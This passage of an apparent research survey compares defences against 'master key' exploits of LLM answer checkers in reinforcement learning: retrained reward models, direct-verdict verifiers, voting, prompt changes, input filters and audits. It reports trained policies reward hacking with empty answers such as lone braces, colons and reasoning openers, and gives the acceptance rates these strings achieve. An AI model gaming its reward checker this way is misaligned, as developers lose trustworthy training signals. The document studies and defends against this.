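Zhao and colleagues built two checkers, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, to resist master keys. They started from the 160,000 labelled answers that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM, and randomly drew 20,000 questions from that set. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, solve each question step by step, then kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. A typical first sentence said that the task was to find the mode, median and average of some donations, but didn't calculate any of them.

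They then fine-tuned the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 for one pass over all 180,000 examples. None of the ten master keys appeared among the added sentences, so the keys remained a fair test.

The table compares the results with the untuned 7-billion-parameter model and with Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model as Master-RM-7B but no added sentences. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers. VerifyBench-Hard is a harder version of VerifyBench, the public set of human-labeled answers.

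| Checker | Master keys, average | Master keys, worst case | Agreement with people | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 95.2% | 86.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the original 160,000 examples. They account for 11.5 of the 12.5 points between the untuned model and Master-RM-7B, and the added sentences for the last point. (Even the 11.5 points may not be entirely due to training, because the untuned model received a different prompt.)

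The added sentences mattered on only one of the five test sets, NaturalReasoning. On the other four, Multi-sub RM already accepted each key for at most 0.5% of the questions. On NaturalReasoning, it accepted keys 5.2% of the time on average, compared with 0.7% for Master-RM-7B. Acceptance of a blank space fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, and acceptance of "Thought process:" fell from 10.9% to 2.0%. The colon remained the most successful key, at 2.9%, or about 145 of the 5,000 questions.

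The result for the blank is encouraging because the added examples were sentences rather than symbols. Zhao and colleagues did not test the Master-RMs on random strings, claims of correctness or instructions to the judge. They also note that their examples cover only the start of a solution, and that phrases from the end, such as those announcing a check of the answer, need separate work.

The larger Master-RM-32B accepted the keys more often than Master-RM-7B, and on average only slightly less often than Multi-sub RM. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a 32-billion-parameter checker without the added sentences, so the effect of those sentences at that size is unknown.

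Making checkers reject empty answers seems to do little harm. A difference of 0.01 in agreement on 500 answers is too small to matter, and Master-RM-7B did slightly worse than Multi-sub RM on one benchmark and slightly better on the other. But these scores combine wrong rejections with wrong acceptances, so a checker could have wrongly rejected a few more correct answers without this showing in its score.

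The labels could cause such losses, because the first sentence of a solution to an easy question may already contain the answer. Labeling that sentence NO would then teach the checker to reject a correct response. Zhao and colleagues report checking the sentences for overlap with the master keys, but they don't report checking whether the sentences contain answers.

The only outside comparison is in *AdvJudge-Zero*, where Li and colleagues compare Master-RM with their own competing defence. On held-out tests, they report a false positive rate of 1.00% for the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM, and 0.50% and 0.58% for two versions of their own checker. With 1,200 trials, Master-RM wrongly accepted 12 answers and the other two accepted 6 and 7, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison supports the claim that Master-RM-7B resists strings outside its training data, but no published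 training run has used that model to supply the reward.

### Retraining on strings from an automated search

As a defence, Li and colleagues fine-tuned judges with LoRA, using the strings from their automated search as negative examples. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

They then trained policies with GRPO on MATH, using ten random seeds with the original judge and ten with the retrained one. The runs with the original judge are the ones mentioned earlier, half of which collapsed. According to Gupta and Joshi, retraining reduced the average number of wrong acceptances per run from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The average fell much further than the median because a few collapsed runs had produced most of the errors. Across two datasets, retraining prevented all eight collapses that wrong acceptances had caused.

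Responses also stayed longer with the retrained judge, settling at an average of about 85 words. With the original judge, the average drifted towards 30 words as answers in the collapsing runs got shorter.

This is the best training evidence for any of these remedies. If each run had still had a one in two chance of collapsing, the chance that all ten would avoid it was about 0.1%. However, the evidence comes from one pairing of policy and judge, and a stronger policy may write strings that this one never tried.

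The retrained judges were less reliable against new strings. Li and colleagues repeated their search using each retrained judge's own output distribution. None of 50 attempts succeeded against Omni-Judge, and none of 807 against a judge from the Qwen3 family. Fifty failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 6%, while 807 failures put the upper limit on that rate below 0.4%.

Strings found by a new search on two other models worked better. Omni-Judge accepted them 31% of the time after simple retraining and 12.25% after retraining on more varied examples. Retraining on only ten strings also did poorly, leaving a 15% false positive rate. Li and colleagues call this ten-string retraining the Master-RM recipe, although Zhao and colleagues trained on 20,000 sentences and kept the ten keys for testing. Both teams' results suggest that a checker needs many varied examples to learn to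 reject empty answers in general.

By the growth condition, an empty answer that the checker still accepts 12% of the time becomes less common on questions where the policy's other outputs are accepted more often than that, but it can spread on questions the policy almost never solves. A developer could therefore retrain the checker in rounds, each time auditing the policy, adding the empty answers it writes to the checker's training set, and continuing to train the policy with the new checker. The policy's own outputs are the most relevant examples, though the published test used strings that the researchers had collected before training.

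### A direct verdict instead of reasoning

Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers, such as xVerify, whenever a checker needs a model. They trained with xVerify-3B-Ia, using the same policy, questions and hybrid design as in the run that ended in braces and gibberish. With xVerify, the training reward stayed close to the oracle reward, and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME problems reached 21.7.

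That score is 1.3 points higher than the best of the other runs on the same questions. Their best saved policies scored 20.4 with the untuned base model, 18.4 with General-Verifier, 17.8 with the exploited verifier and 15.3 with rules alone. But the test has only 30 problems, so the lead is less than half a problem. xVerify's score had also moved by more than five points in the last 150 steps.

Its cost in rejected correct answers is low. The next table shows how the hybrids performed on ordinary answers to Skywork-OR1 questions.

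| Model behind the HuggingFace rules | Correct answers rejected, per 1,000 | Wrong answers, per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 123 | 12 |
| Untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model | 97 | 46 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 67 | 41 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 42 | 11 |
| General-Verifier | 24 | 20 |

Adding xVerify to the rules recovered about two-thirds of the correct answers the rules had rejected, without increasing the share of accepted answers that were wrong. General-Verifier recovered more but also accepted more wrong answers.

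The run doesn't show that xVerify resisted the exploit because it gives a direct verdict, since it also differs from the exploited verifier in size, base model and training data. A single run without an exploit is also weak evidence of resistance, because the same policy failed to exploit the untuned model, even though that model is known to be vulnerable to lone symbols.

The benefit for the finished policy may be modest too. Gupta and Joshi report that when xVerify's developers replaced a rule-based checker with xVerify as the reward, the policy's score rose by only 0.8 points, even though xVerify was far more accurate on fixed test sets. A trained checker that gives its verdict directly is still a sensible default, because it performs well on ordinary answers, takes little compute to run, and has resisted nearly every probe.

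### Reasoning first, then voting

Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they had judges reason through the comparison and took a majority vote of five, although asking a judge to explain its comparison seems likely to expose an empty answer.

The average acceptance rate rose for Qwen2.5-7B and fell for Qwen2.5-72B, but the larger model's worst-case rate rose from 90.9% to 97.0%. A policy trained against that model could therefore have found a more reliable exploit than before.

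The same change can have opposite effects on two models, even with the same questions. On Multi-subject RLVR, reasoning and voting cut the larger model's average from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised the smaller model's from 9.0% to 34.6%. A developer can't assume that a result for one model applies to another in the same family.

Voting helps only when the judge is usually right. If each verdict has an independent 30% chance of accepting a brace, a majority of five accepts it about 16% of the time, but if the chance is 70%, that rises to about 84%. If the judge always gives the same verdict on a given question, five votes are no better than one.

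Requiring all five verdicts to be YES would reject more empty answers, but also more correct ones. A brace with a 70% chance of a YES on each verdict would pass only 17% of the time, and a correct answer with a 95% chance on each would pass 77% of the time. The checker would also have to write out its reasoning 40,960 times to give five verdicts on each of the 8,192 outputs in one of Huang and colleagues' training steps.

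Neither voting rule appears to have been tested in training with an answer checker. Reasoning without voting has been tested. Huang and colleagues did eight runs with a model in the checker, and in seven of them the model reasoned before judging. Three of those seven ended in reward hacking, so reasoning doesn't always prevent exploits.

Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size on open-ended tasks without a reference answer. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fooled the separate gold judge, and they won 89.6% of their comparisons in a creative-writing test.

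### Leaving out the question

The simplest change a developer can make is to remove the question from the checker's prompt. Qwen2.5-72B then accepted almost none of the empty answers on mathematical questions, and Zhao and colleagues recommend the change for mathematics. The fix is incomplete even there, because Qwen2.5-7B without the question still accepted "Solution" for 22.2% of the MATH problems and "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 16.8%.

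A checker can't judge some correct answers without seeing the question. If the question asks for a length in metres, the reference is 3, and the policy writes "300 cm", a checker that sees only the two answers can't tell what unit the 3 stands for. In a multiple-choice question, the reference may be "B" while the policy writes out the text of option B. Answers to open-ended questions are even harder to check, since two long explanations may be equivalent answers to one question but not to another.

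Zhao and colleagues measured only wrong acceptances with the shorter prompt, so we don't know whether it makes the checker reject more correct answers. Huang and colleagues' run with an untuned model probably also left out the question, and it produced their best average on DeepscaleR. That suggests any increase in wrong rejections is tolerable for mathematics, where most answers make sense on their own. A developer can measure the increase by sending the same correct answers to the checker with both prompts.

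### Why a hybrid checker doesn't help

Hybrid checkers are often a good choice for ordinary answers, but they give no direct protection against empty ones. A hybrid accepts an output with probability

a_hybrid = a_rules + (1 − a_rules) × a_model

where a_rules is the chance that the rules accept it and a_model is the chance that the model accepts it after the rules have rejected it. For a brace, a_rules is zero, so a_hybrid equals a_model.

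The rules can help indirectly by increasing the reward for real answers. On DeepscaleR, the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 77.4% of correct answers alone and 96.8% when it ran after the rules. If the policy solves a question half the time, its correct answers earn an average of about 0.39 per attempt with the model alone and 0.48 with the hybrid. Answering with a brace that the model accepts 45% of the time would therefore earn more than trying to solve the question under the model alone, but less under the hybrid. On a question that the policy never solves, the rules make no difference.

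Gupta and Joshi describe another hybrid, TinyV, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model checks only the answers that the rules reject. It raised the policy's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. Its developers did not report the model's false positive rate, so TinyV could have the same weakness.

A safer version would limit when the model can overrule the rules. Huang and colleagues advise using rules alone wherever they have both high precision and high recall. A developer could use rules alone when the reference answer is a plain number and let the model overrule them only on other questions. This would have blocked both exploits in the published transcripts, where the reference answers were 0.3 and 2039191. But it would reject correct answers that the rules can't parse, such as a number written in words, and it wouldn't protect questions with other kinds of reference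 answer.

### Filtering answers before the model sees them

A developer can also reject suspicious outputs with a short program that runs before the model. Each filter catches some empty answers, misses others, and may wrongly reject a different group of correct answers.

| Filter | Empty answers it stops | Correct answers it could reject | Empty answers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two characters | Lone symbols | "5", "B", "x" | Openers, gibberish |
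| At least one letter or digit | Lone symbols, blanks | "<", "∞", "{}" for the empty set | Openers, gibberish |
| At most 200 characters | Long gibberish | Large matrices, piecewise functions, written explanations | Symbols, openers |
| At most five times the reference's length | Most long gibberish | Expanded expressions | Symbols, some openers |
| A digit whenever the reference has one | Symbols and openers on those questions | "x + x" for 2x, "half" for 1/2 | Most long gibberish |
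| A marked box | Unboxed openers and blanks | Correct answers outside the box | Any boxed string |

The fourth filter would reject one of Huang and colleagues' examples of a correct answer. In LaTeX, their reference for "n choose 4" has 5 characters, while the policy's expanded fraction has 27, just over the limit of 25. An answer such as "5 metres" would also fail if the reference were "5".

Running the filter after the rules avoids many of these losses. When the reference is 5 and the policy writes "5", the rules accept the answer before the filter runs. A ban on single characters then rejects a correct answer only if the rules missed it, such as "5" when the reference is "five". This order helps less on a set like WebInstruct-Verified, because the HuggingFace rules rejected more than half of the correct answers there, so many more of them would reach the filter.

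Requiring a letter or digit is probably the best of these filters for mathematics. It rejects lone braces and punctuation marks but few correct answers. Reasoning openers are harder to stop because a list of banned phrases catches only the exact phrases on it.

A filter that rejects lone braces also changes what the policy learns, since training can still reinforce any empty answer that passes both the filter and the checker model. Cheng and colleagues' policy evaded a repetition formula in this way. Even a style check by a language model, as in Gaia2, could have weaknesses of its own.

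Before using a filter, a developer can run it on saved answers that people or a reliable oracle have marked correct. If it rejects 2 of 1,000, the overall rate of false rejections is low, but those two may come from a class of questions whose correct answers the filter always rejects, such as those that ask for an inequality sign. The policy would then never receive a reward for answering those questions correctly.

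### Adding labels from outside the checker

Some remedies leave the checker unchanged and add a second source of rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with an accurate oracle on some training steps. When they used the oracle on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required the oracle on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the string that triggered the error.

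Moya and colleagues instead use audits to correct each update. An auditor labels some of the accepted responses as right or wrong. The method computes a policy change that would make the wrong ones less likely, removes any part that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the normal update. Acceptance still rises as before, so any fall in wrong accepted answers means an equal rise in correct ones. This holds exactly only under the paper's assumptions, which include a checker that never rejects a correct answer. In a simpler experiment, keeping the whole change reduced correct answers along with wrong ones at first.

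In a test of the method, a small language model had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right ending, which the model could copy. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When an auditor labelled a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2% of the model's responses were correct, compared with 97.2% with full auditing.

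Audits on that scale would require a lot of labelling in a longer run. With 8,192 outputs per step and 55% accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones takes about 1,100 labels per step, or nearly 800,000 over 700 steps. The test also made auditing easier, because accepted wrong answers made up 30% of the examples that the researchers used to prepare the starting policy. If only one output in 1,000 is a brace and the checker accepts 30% of the braces, the same auditing rate would catch one about every two steps.
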